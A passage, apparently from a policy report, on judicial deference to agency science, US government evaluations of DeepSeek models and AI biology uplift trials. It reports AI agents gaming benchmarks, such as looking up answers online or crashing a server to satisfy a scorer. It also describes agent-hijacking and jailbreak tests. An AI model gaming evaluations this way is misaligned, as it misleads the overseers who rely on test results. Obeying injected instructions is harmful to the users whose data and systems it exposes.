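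If a model fails 60 times in a row, the upper limit on its success rate is still 5%. An agency can cite that figure to explain why it won't declare the model safe, but under Clark's reasoning it could not use the figure to justify a ban, because the same data are compatible with a success rate of zero.

### Ethylene oxide: how a contested estimate survived

Ethylene oxide is a gas used to make antifreeze and plastics and to sterilise medical equipment. Under the Clean Air Act, EPA must tighten its emission standards if the remaining risk to public health is unacceptable. In 2020 it tightened them for a group of chemical plants after calculating that the most exposed neighbours faced a lifetime cancer risk four times the level it generally considers acceptable.

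That calculation depended on a 2016 assessment that had taken EPA 18 years. EPA used a government study of sterilisation workers, with about 17,000 data points, and fitted several curves relating lymphoid cancer risk to exposure. It chose a curve made of two straight lines, steep at low exposures and flatter at higher ones. The low end mattered most, because neighbours breathe far less of the gas than workers did. Texas's environmental agency fitted one shallow line and estimated a risk about 3,000 times lower.

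Huntsman Petrochemical and two trade associations sued. They argued that the study had few exposure measurements from before 1978, that EPA had chosen its curve by "simply eyeballing" graphs, and that the agency should have used the Texas model. In *Huntsman Petrochemical LLC v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the D.C. Circuit rejected every argument. Judge Bradley Garcia wrote that courts give EPA's evaluation of scientific data an "extreme degree of deference", particularly on statistics and modelling.

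The result rested on EPA's answers to the objections as well as on deference. Garcia went through the objections one by one and noted that the companies had identified no issue from the rulemaking that EPA had failed to answer. On the missing measurements, the study's scientists had estimated early exposures from records of each plant and year, and EPA's Science Advisory Board had called the data the most appropriate to use. On the objection to judging curves by eye, EPA had first calculated how well each curve fitted all the data, then used the graphs to compare the curves' fit at low exposures, as its guidance allowed.

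The most technical dispute was over how many adjustable numbers EPA's curve had. A statistical test of fit penalises a curve for each number that the modeller adjusts, so that complicated curves aren't automatically favoured. The companies said EPA should have counted the point where its two lines met as a third adjustable number. EPA defended its count of two and added that a count of three would not have changed its choice, which made the dispute almost irrelevant to the outcome.

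EPA also gave specific reasons for rejecting the alternative. Texas had tested EPA's model against deaths in the workers' study and concluded that it predicted far too many. Because the workers were healthier than other people, Texas had allowed for a death rate 15% to 16% lower, but EPA said the data showed it was 22% to 28% lower. EPA also pointed out that a graph Texas had adjusted in its own favour implied that people with no added exposure had twice their normal risk.

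The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality disputed this in its *Final Brief of Amicus Curiae in Supp. of Petitioners* (2024), arguing that its own model predicted cancer accurately and that other tests of accuracy were inconclusive once EPA's mathematical error was corrected. Garcia conceded that the Texas approach "may have advantages". The court decided only that EPA had explained its choice. Since the two agencies started from much the same evidence and differed 3,000-fold, the ruling should not be read as proof that EPA's number is right.

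Timing also helped EPA. Texas finished its assessment after the comment period had closed, so EPA reopened the matter, invited comments on the Texas model and then explained why it was rejecting that model. An AI agency might have to do this often, since a better test or a new version of the AI model could appear while the agency was still writing the rule.

The ruling does not bind EPA to its estimate. EPA has since proposed to rescind a 2024 risk review of commercial sterilisation plants and has changed its position on the estimate. Earthjustice's *Comments on EPA's Proposal to Repeal Public Health Regulations for Ethylene Oxide* argues that EPA has not adequately explained the change and has ignored evidence that it and the D.C. Circuit had already addressed. Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on EtO NESHAP Reconsideration* (2026) recounts an earlier reversal, in which EPA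 decided in 2006 that the plants needed no further controls, then found in 2016 that ethylene oxide was much more potent than it had thought. Deference lets an agency change its mind in either direction, but the agency must give the court a fuller explanation if it contradicts its own earlier factual findings.

### What the end of deference on legal questions changes

Six weeks before the ethylene oxide ruling, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright*. Under *Chevron*, judges had for 40 years accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. They may still find an agency's view persuasive. The companies quickly sent *Loper Bright* to the D.C. Circuit, according to Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Makes Clear Loper Bright Did Not End Deference to Agency* (2024), but Garcia's opinion does not mention it. That omission is weaker evidence of continued deference than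 the title suggests, but it is consistent with the Supreme Court's statement that the Administrative Procedure Act still calls for deference to agencies on facts and policy.

In the leaded petrol case, Wright gave "great deference" to EPA's reading of "will endanger". A judge today would have to interpret those words independently, and might side with the four dissenters. But Wright also had strong arguments from the text, so the result could well be the same. A judge who agreed with EPA's reading would defer as much as before to EPA's treatment of the blood studies.

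Under *Loper Bright*, if a statute leaves a judgement to the agency, for instance by telling it to do what is "appropriate", judges should determine the limits of that discretion and check that the agency reasoned sensibly within them. This will cause arguments about AI laws, which raise both legal questions, such as whether "critical harm" includes a large financial loss, and mainly factual ones, such as whether a model's test results show that such a loss is likely.

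In *Seven County*, a 2025 case about a railway in Utah, the Supreme Court reinforced the distinction by telling judges to defer substantially to an agency's reasonable factual and technical choices in an environmental review. But an agency can still lose if it leaves an objection unanswered. In *Ohio v. EPA*, decided the day before *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court blocked an EPA plan to reduce smog while the lawsuits over it continued. Five justices thought EPA had probably failed to explain whether the plan still made sense if some of the states dropped out. A testing agency could therefore face more legal risk from ignoring one comment about leaked exercises than from making a debatable choice of statistics.

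### One evaluation under different statutes

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could require approval for the release of AI models, and they worry that rulemaking may be too slow for the technology. Suppose Congress gives an agency power over AI models, and the agency tests one model on 50 hacking exercises. It discards five that had leaked and reports that the model broke into 16 of the remaining 45 networks without help. On that evidence alone, it bars the developer from selling access without checking customers' identities. The developer sues, arguing that the test networks had no defenders and that nobody has shown that criminals would use the model.

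| The agency may act if | What the evaluation contributes | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| the model "may present an unreasonable risk", and the agency only orders more tests | A good reason for suspicion | The order probably stands |
| the model "will endanger" public safety; arbitrary-and-capricious review | Evidence of ability, but none about use | Uncertain; depends on how well the agency explains the route to harm |
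| the model poses a "significant risk"; substantial evidence | One part of a risk estimate | The court probably sets the rule aside |
| the model "can break into computer networks without human help" | Direct evidence of what the law asks | The rule probably stands |
| the developer has not shown that the model is safe | Evidence the developer must answer | The rule probably stands |

The first wording comes from the Toxic Substances Control Act, under which EPA can require companies to test a chemical. Even that low threshold requires some factual support. In *Shell Chem. Co. v. EPA* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1987), a court put a testing rule on hold because the two sides disagreed about whether use of the chemical was rising or falling.

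The agency could improve its chances of meeting the "significant risk" standard with rough estimates. It might estimate from police records that people who could use such a model make 200 serious attempts a year. If experts estimated that the model would raise their success rate from 5% to 8%, and a successful attack costs $2 million on average, the added harm would be 200 × 0.03 × $2 million, or $12 million a year. The developer would dispute every figure, but the agency would have made the finding that OSHA left out, and the court could review it.

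If the law makes the developer prove safety, uncertainty counts against the developer. Manufacturers of new tobacco products bear this burden before the Food and Drug Administration. In 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that the agency had unfairly changed its evidence requirements when it refused to authorise flavoured e-cigarettes. An AI developer with the same burden would have to defend the claim that its model is not dangerous.

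The capability wording suits an evaluation best, because Congress would already have decided that a model with this ability is dangerous enough to restrict. The parties would then argue mostly about the word "can". The developer would say that a model that fails 29 of 45 attempts, using tools that no customer gets, cannot really do the task. After *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide what "can" means, unless Congress had specified the success rate, tools and budget in the statute or told the agency to set them.

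## The US evaluations of DeepSeek models, tested against the information-quality rules

The American government already publishes evaluations that could drive customers away from an AI developer. Since September 2025, CAISI has released reports comparing Chinese models with American ones. Two of them concern DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models. The reports don't restrict anyone, so if DeepSeek sued over them, it would probably lose for the same reason the tobacco companies lost their case over secondhand smoke. But it could ask NIST to correct the reports under the IQA.

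### What CAISI published

The first report came out on September 30, 2025. According to the accompanying release, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of the DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark, and the gap was widest in software engineering and hacking. One American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified as GPT-5-mini, did similar work for 35% less on average.

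Two of the tests concerned security. One measured agent hijacking, which NIST defines as an attack that hides instructions in an email, website or code repository that an AI agent will read. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow such instructions. In CAISI's simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. The other test used a common jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in the release that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous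 and shortsighted".

In December 2025 CAISI reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but CAISI described it as only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. The scores only partly fit that description. Kimi and V3.1 both got 40.0% on Cybench, a set of problems from hacking competitions. On CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on known software flaws, Kimi got 50.5% and V3.1 got 36.7%. Kimi also beat GPT-5 on one mathematics benchmark.

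CAISI (2026) then evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on May 1. Its main finding was that V4's capabilities "lag behind the frontier by about 8 months". CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields, and two of the nine were not public. CAISI built one of them, PortBench, in which a model rewrites a software tool in another programming language. The other was the "semi-private" set of ARC-AGI-2, abstract reasoning puzzles that a few outside parties may have seen.

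| Benchmark | Field | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (estimated from part of the test) |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench (private) | Software engineering | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
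| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | no score | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| Overall ability, in points | | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

V4 did better on cost than its predecessor. CAISI compared it with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model left after CAISI excluded those that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

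### How CAISI arrived at eight months

CAISI calculates its overall score using item response theory, a method for marking exams. If students take different exams, their percentages are hard to compare, because 50% on a hard exam may be better than 70% on an easy one. The method therefore uses all the results to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. CAISI treated 35 AI models as the students and tasks from 16 benchmarks (the current nine plus some older ones) as the questions.

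In CAISI's version of the method, a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between the model's ability *θ* and the task's difficulty *δ*. Every 400 points of advantage multiplies the odds of success by ten, so the chance is 1/(1 + 10^(−(*θ* − *δ*)/400)). A model that solves half of a set of tasks of difficulty 1,000 therefore has an ability of about 1,000, while a model that solves half of a set of difficulty 800 has an ability of about 800, even though both score 50%. On a task of difficulty 800, V4 should succeed 50% of the time, Opus 4.6 76% and GPT-5.5 93%. On a task of difficulty 1,200, the chances are 9%, 24% and 59%.

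CAISI plotted each model's ability against its release date and fitted separate trend lines to the leading American and Chinese models. The American line was about eight months ahead. V4 also performed about as well as GPT-5, released about eight months earlier.

CAISI gave a 95% confidence interval for V4's ability but none for the eight-month estimate. Opus 4.6 came out about six months after GPT-5 and scored about 200 points higher, so the American frontier was rising by about 33 points a month. At that rate, the 28-point margin on V4's score translates to a rough margin of a little under a month.

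The choice of benchmarks mattered much more. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its technical report, V4 was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests, and came within a point of it on GPQA-Diamond. Most of V4's deficit came from CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, none of which DeepSeek had reported.

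A single scale assumes that all the tasks measure much the same ability, which is doubtful for a model that is excellent at mathematics and mediocre at hacking. In a later report on another Chinese model, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), CAISI fitted a separate scale for hacking. GLM-5.2, released in June, was overall about as capable as an American model from the previous December, but in hacking it matched one from February. Its lag was therefore about six months overall and four months in hacking.

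### The published criticism

Eric Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* called the September 2025 report "a political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford makes AI models without the usual refusals and strongly supports open-source software, so he isn't a neutral critic. He objected that nobody could verify CAISI's private benchmarks, that CAISI had not compared DeepSeek with other open models such as Llama and Mistral, and that it had blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's service, which sends data to China, and running a downloaded copy, which sends no data out.

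Hartford's strongest complaint is about the private benchmarks. His complaint about open models is only partly right, because gpt-oss is an open American model and CAISI tested it. The scores that CAISI republished in December support his case better than his own argument does. V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks in that table, although GPT-5 beat V3.1 on all eight. The claim that DeepSeek lags behind the best American model is therefore well supported, but the release's wording, "DeepSeek lags behind U.S. models", is too broad. Hartford also spent much of the essay denying that DeepSeek's models contain spyware, which CAISI had not alleged in the release.

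CAISI does not seem to have answered Hartford. But two months after the September report, it published more damaging evidence about its own tests. CAISI had searched its records for cheating by AI agents and found that GPT-5 had solved three Cybench problems by looking up the answers online. On CVE-Bench, Opus 4 and several OpenAI models had satisfied the scoring program without exploiting the intended flaw. One model flooded the target server with random data until it stopped responding. CAISI had used both benchmarks in its DeepSeek comparison, but it did not say whether the cheating had affected the published scores.

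Any inflation would have favoured the American models, since CAISI found no DeepSeek model that had successfully looked up a Cybench answer. Even so, the cheating probably doesn't explain the gap. Cybench has 40 tasks, so three illegitimate successes could have added at most 7.5 percentage points to GPT-5's score if it tried each task once, and less if it tried several times. GPT-5 led V3.1 by 33.5 points. CAISI did not name GPT-5 among the models that cheated on CVE-Bench, where it led V3.1 by 29 points.

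### Would NIST consider a request?

NIST posts the requests for correction it receives, and none appears to concern an AI evaluation. The closest precedent concerns a benchmark for encryption software. Bernstein (2025), a cryptographer at the University of Illinois Chicago, asked NIST in May of that year to correct a table in a report on encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers. He had helped design one of the methods, and he said that NIST had overstated that method's computing time by about a factor of four because NIST had copied measurements of old software and presented them as measurements of the current version.

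NIST (2025) refused his request after 89 days. It first held that the report was a "fundamental research communication", which its information-quality guidelines do not cover. It also answered his points, saying that it had copied the number correctly from its source, that he had challenged only one of the 48 figures from that source, and that a better figure would not have changed its conclusions. The main dispute was whether the measurements were of the current version. NIST said it was confident that they were but gave no evidence.

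NIST could try the same exclusion against DeepSeek. Its rules exempt "findings, reports, and other materials" that its employees publish. A broad reading would exempt almost everything CAISI does. DeepSeek could answer that NIST lists web sites among the formats its rules cover, and that its definition of dissemination includes information that "forms any part of the support of the policies of the Agency". CAISI did the evaluations because the president had told it to evaluate Chinese models in his AI Action Plan, and it published them in its own name, without individual authors. DeepSeek seems to have the better argument, but NIST would decide whether the exclusion applies.

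The information-quality rules don't cover Lutnick's remarks because they appeared in a press release. A petitioner who objected to the tone of the September release would have to find the same fault in the full report. The V4 evaluation is easier to challenge, since CAISI published its findings directly on a web page.

DeepSeek would almost certainly qualify as an affected person, because NIST's definition of a person includes corporations and does not mention nationality. The definition also includes state and local governments but not foreign ones, so the Chinese government might not qualify. An American company that hosts V4 for its customers could also file a request, and might prefer to do so itself because officials could dismiss one from DeepSeek as Chinese lobbying.

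It is harder to show that the V4 evaluation is influential information. NIST (2019) denied producing any, and its position has not changed. This may be correct for the V4 evaluation, because no federal decision is known to depend on it. That could change quickly, because NIST has an agreement with the General Services Administration under which CAISI supports AI evaluation in federal procurement. If the government refused to buy V4 mainly because of CAISI's results, those results would be a principal basis for a federal decision.

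*Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an August 2026 Just Security article by a former State Department official, goes much further, proposing that the Commerce Department use test results to decide which Chinese models American firms may host. The official argues that restrictions based on published evidence would be more likely to survive a legal challenge. They probably would, but NIST could then no longer plausibly call the evidence uninfluential, so CAISI would need outside peer review and far more documentation than it published with its V4 evaluation.

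### A hypothetical request for correction

Nobody has filed the following request. It contains the elements that NIST requires apart from contact details.

> DeepSeek submits this request under Section 515 of Public Law 106-554 concerning the statement on NIST's web page of May 1, 2026, that DeepSeek V4's capabilities "lag behind the frontier by about 8 months". DeepSeek sells access to V4, and customers who believe the statement may choose a competitor. The statement does not meet NIST's objectivity standard. CAISI gave no uncertainty estimate for the eight-month figure, did not show how far the figure depends on two non-public test sets, and estimated V4's hacking score from an undisclosed number of tasks. DeepSeek asks NIST to publish a range for the lag, to recalculate it without each non-public test set, and to state how many hacking tasks V4 attempted.

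NIST would have to answer each of these points, and the answers would not be equally good.

DeepSeek's best argument about objective presentation is that the headline, "8 months", leaves out how uneven the result was, including that V4 beat Opus 4.6 in mathematics. CAISI can reply that it printed every score on the same page, along with DeepSeek's more favourable results, and called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested. It also reported that V4 was usually cheaper than its American rival, which suggests it was not trying to make DeepSeek look bad. NIST would very likely reject DeepSeek's objection. The September release is exempt, though the equivalent complaint about it would be stronger, because CAISI wrote there that DeepSeek's models cost more than "comparable U.S. models" but gave a figure for only one such model.

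DeepSeek has stronger grounds for challenging the choice of comparison. CAISI gave equal weight to each of its five fields, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only one of the nine current benchmarks in abstract reasoning, so that one semi-private test may have had up to a fifth of the total weight. V4 did badly on it. In July, CAISI left ARC-AGI-2 out when it fitted its overall scale for GLM-5.2. DeepSeek could reasonably ask why CAISI left out a test that could have counted for so much two months earlier, in May.

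CAISI's best answer is that it had committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, a precaution that EPA failed to take with its statistical test for secondhand smoke. That answer would be more convincing if CAISI had published the list in advance, with its reasons for choosing each test. NIST could also give the answer that EPA gave the barium producer. The request would probably fail on this point. But recalculating the lag without ARC-AGI-2 would take little work, and if the lag remained near eight months, the objection would be much weaker.

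A request for correction could also challenge how CAISI compared models in its security tests. In its July report, CAISI tested American models with the filters that their developers add to the public service, but tested downloaded Chinese models, including V4, without extra filters. DeepSeek could say that CAISI compared finished products with a component. CAISI would reply that people who download V4 get it without filters, and that anyone can remove the refusals built into the model itself. Both are right, and CAISI disclosed the difference, so NIST would have little to correct.

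V4's scores are unusually easy to check for reproducibility because anyone can download the model. CAISI named the software it used to run the agents, set the same token budget for every model on a given benchmark, and followed DeepSeek's recommended settings. An outsider could rerun the seven public benchmarks and see whether V4 scored about the same. The strongest objection is that outsiders can't rerun PortBench. Hartford concluded from a similar complaint that CAISI's work "isn't science".

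But publishing the tasks would spoil the test, since the solutions could end up in the next model's training data. NIST gave this reason for the wider programme of AI tests it began in July 2026, which uses data that developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Test security resembles the interests that OMB's guidelines let an agency protect, though the guidelines do not name it.

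NIST would therefore probably win, especially if the information isn't influential. If the information were influential, CAISI would have to make up for the secrecy of its tasks with robustness checks. It could report the overall result with and without PortBench, publish tasks after retiring them, and let a university team rerun the private tasks under a confidentiality agreement. DeepSeek couldn't do the rerun, because it could train its next model on the tasks.

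DeepSeek's objection that CAISI did not fully disclose its methods is hard to answer. V4's only current hacking score is an estimate. CAISI ran V4 on part of CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 hacking problems, and used item response theory to estimate its results on the rest. It marked the score as imputed but did not say how many problems V4 had attempted or how large the estimate's error was. In July it published standard errors for V4's other scores but still not for this one. This omission is worse than a similar one in mathematics would be, because hacking is the field where a wrong score could matter most to security.

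CAISI also checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. That doesn't show that CAISI had set V4 up well for long agent tasks, where V4 did worst. Small setup choices can affect scores. In July, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics benchmarks without a prompt its developer recommended. CAISI could reply that it disclosed its settings, formula and weights, and had promised a fuller account of its methods. DeepSeek would still have a good chance of getting the number of hacking problems added to the page. GAO would count that as a partial correction even if the eight-month figure stayed.

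DeepSeek's strongest objection would be about uncertainty. NIST policy 1800.00 requires measurement results to include "quantitative statements of their uncertainty". CAISI gives these for the overall scores, but it qualifies the eight-month lag only with the word "about". CAISI could respond that a difference between two trend lines is an interpretation, not a measurement, and that its chart shows error bars. That response is weak because the lag is the number people will repeat. In July, CAISI drew a 95% confidence band around its trend lines and wrote that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open model, so it could have done something similar for V4. NIST would probably add a range or a caveat to the page, but it might ignore the objection. When Bernstein cited the same policy in 2025, NIST did not address it in its reply, although its procedures call for a point-by-point response.

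If a single objection succeeded, CAISI would probably need to change very little. V4 scored 34 points below GPT-5.5 on PortBench, more than five times the standard error of that difference. No plausible correction would put V4 level with the best American model in software engineering, though one might change the estimated lag from eight months to six or ten.

### How NIST's own guidance helps both sides

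Early in 2026 NIST issued two documents on how to run and report benchmark tests. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published in February, covers statistics and tests its methods on results from 22 models and three benchmarks.

The main distinction, as NIST summarises it, is between benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular questions in a test, and generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. Generalised accuracy is more uncertain, because a different selection of questions might have been easier or harder. The difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalised accuracy.

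The version of CVE-Bench in which CAISI found cheating had 15 tasks. If a model solves the same ten every time, its benchmark accuracy is exactly two-thirds. But if the 15 tasks are a random sample of many similar software flaws, its generalised accuracy could be anywhere from about 42% to 85%. In the DeepSeek comparison, Opus 4 scored 66.7% on CVE-Bench and V3.1 scored 36.7%. If these scores came from two independent samples of 15 tasks, the 30-point gap would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 34 points, so it would not be statistically significant.

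This simple calculation is too pessimistic, because both models attempted the same tasks and probably did poorly on many of the same ones. A task-by-task comparison would give a narrower margin of error. Cybench has more tasks, and GPT-5's lead of 33.5 points there has a margin of error of about 20 points by the same simple method. The lead would still exceed that margin after a deduction of 7.5 points for cheating.

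A petitioner could quote *AI 800-3* against the V4 evaluation. In February, NIST advised evaluators to define which kind of accuracy they were measuring. In May, CAISI published a table of percentages without doing so, and left out the standard errors. The word "capabilities" in the headline suggests generalised accuracy, which needs the wider margin of error. CAISI could answer that item response theory, which it used for the overall score, is closely related to the statistical models that Keller and colleagues recommend, since both estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model. That is a good defence of the overall score, but it doesn't cover the nine separate percentages or change the fact that the sample, as in the foam study, wasn't random.

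The other document, *AI 800-2*, is still a draft. It covers how to choose benchmarks, run tests and report results. A report that followed it closely should be easier to defend, because the agency could show that it had applied a general practice instead of choosing methods to suit one company. CAISI wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge" and asked the public which ones were already established.

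DeepSeek could cite that sentence as an admission that CAISI has no settled method, but the argument is as weak here as it was when the corn growers made it about atrazine.

A more effective challenge would show that CAISI had departed from a specific practice in its own draft. CAISI would reply that the draft is voluntary and unfinished, but that reply will weaken as others adopt the document. NAAIMES, the network of government testing institutes, already cites the draft in its July 2026 guidance on automated evaluations. Princeton University researchers submitted comments on the draft based on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, in which they found signs of a gap between benchmark scores and how reliably agents work in practice.

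NIST's guidelines call for sound methods, and a NIST document describing such methods is an obvious place to look for them. CAISI could protect itself by adding a page to each report that lists which of that document's practices it did not follow and why. For V4, CAISI would have had to explain the missing interval, the imputed hacking score and the weight given to ARC-AGI-2 before DeepSeek could raise them.

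## Trials of whether AI helps novices with biological work

Uplift trials measure whether a person does better with a model than without it. CAISI's reports on DeepSeek instead compare models with one another, which matters less if the fear is that a beginner could make a biological weapon. Uplift trials are also the AI evidence closest to what regulators know from medicine. Since 1962, American law has required drug makers to show that a drug works through controlled trials, in which some patients get the drug and others get something else. An uplift trial tests a model in the same way, by giving it to some participants and not others.

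If participants are randomly assigned to work with or without the model, the groups should otherwise be alike, so a difference in results too large to be luck probably comes from the model. But unlike patients who may be taking a placebo, participants know whether they have a chatbot, and those who expect help may try harder.

### The trials before 2026

OpenAI published the first large trial in January 2024, with 50 people who had biology doctorates and 50 students. All had internet access, and half of each group also had GPT-4. They answered written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and experts marked the answers out of ten for accuracy. GPT-4 raised the average mark by 0.88 among the doctorate holders and 0.25 among the students, but neither increase was statistically significant. RAND, a research organisation, published a smaller trial the same month, in which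 15 teams planned biological attacks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.64 for RAND's trial, so chance alone would often produce as large a gap between teams with and without AI.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than its earlier models. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, name an uplift trial as one of the reasons. Participants in the trial wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average and those with Opus 4 scored 63%, a ratio of 2.53. Anthropic gave each average a margin of 13 points. If both were wrong by the full margin in opposite directions, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. Such a wide range is expected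 with small groups, and Zhang and colleagues say that earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants.

The 2.53 figure is also a ratio of scores, so it doesn't mean that someone with Opus 4 is 2.53 times as likely to acquire a weapon. Anthropic could still reasonably act on this result, because it only had to decide that it could not rule out a serious risk. An agency that had to prove a significant risk would have needed much more evidence.

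### The 2026 trials

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted, without being taught the techniques, five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to have the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know who had used a model. Two funders, the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body set up by AI developers) and Sentinel Bio, each had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

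Zhang and colleagues, from the AI data company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, studied work done entirely on a computer. Their 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the hardest, and used models with the normal safeguards on. Ten people without science backgrounds answered the written questions, alternating between tasks with and without models. The other 47 could program, and typically did a single coding task, either with a model or without one.

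Amazon ran the biggest trial of written plans, in which Gupta and colleagues had 527 non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks for fictional attackers. About 140 of them were assigned to biology. Some had an unreleased model from the start, some had only a search engine, and others wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones were written or revised with the model. Amazon had decided in advance to call uplift "material" only if, for both new and revised plans, it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale.

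The newest trial appeared in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), which accompanied the company's first open-weight model. Twenty people without scientific education had five hours to write a plan for producing a dangerous virus. Half used Beam and half used Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, so the trial had no group working without a model.

| Trial | Groups compared | Outcome | Result |
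|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Several models and the internet; the internet alone | Completed the core laboratory tasks | 5.2% with models, 6.6% without; risk ratio 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Several models and the internet; the internet alone | Accuracy on computer-based problems | About 17% with models, 5% without; odds ratio 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
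| Gupta and colleagues, biology only | One model; a search engine | Expert ratings of written plans | No material uplift under Amazon's rule |
| Reflection AI | Beam; Kimi K3 | Points for a written plan | Average of 0.4 with Beam, 6.6 with Kimi K3; not significant |

The laboratory result rests on nine people, four with models and five without. More people managed the easier task of keeping human cells alive and growing, 68.8% of those with models and 55.3% of those without (p = 0.059). Those with models finished that task about six days sooner on average. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose that analysis after seeing the results, so the estimate is better treated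 as a reason for another trial than as a finding.

### Why the results differ

The laboratory trial and the computer study used many of the same models, including Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the age of the models can't explain why only the computer study found a large effect. Safeguards can't explain it either, because they were off in the laboratory trial, which found the smaller effect. They were on in Zhang and colleagues' computer study but seem to have made little difference, since about 90% of the participants with models gave no sign of trouble getting past them.

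The kind of work is the most likely explanation. A model can often answer a written question by itself, but a novice in a laboratory has to recognise a bad answer and then do the work by hand. Hong and colleagues found that models gave usable instructions for routine procedures but often made mistakes in genetic design. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written, computer and laboratory studies.

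Participants' skill matters too. The same review argues that a lone beginner gains mainly information, while an organised group can turn that information into practical capacity, and that trials should report uplift separately for different kinds of user. In OpenAI's trial, participants with doctorates gained more than students, though the difference could be due to chance. Reflection's participants may have been too inexperienced for the test, since 17 of the 20 scored zero. When almost everyone scores zero, researchers can't tell a slightly helpful model from a useless one.

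Every trial is also somewhat out of date when it appears. Hong and colleagues published their trial in February 2026, but it tested models from the previous summer, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. By April, when CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4, GPT-5.5 was about 460 points above GPT-5 on CAISI's scale of general ability, meaning its odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. Nobody knows how much that improvement would help a beginner in a laboratory.

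### How many people a trial needs

Suppose that 5% of novices complete a task without a model, and an agency wants to know whether a model doubles that to 10%. By convention, a trial should have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the completion rates without and with the model, each group needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

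people. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and represent the two conventions. Here that gives 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09)/0.0025, or about 430 people in each group and 860 in all. If each of them attended as many sessions as Hong and colleagues scheduled, the trial would take about 134,000 hours of laboratory time.

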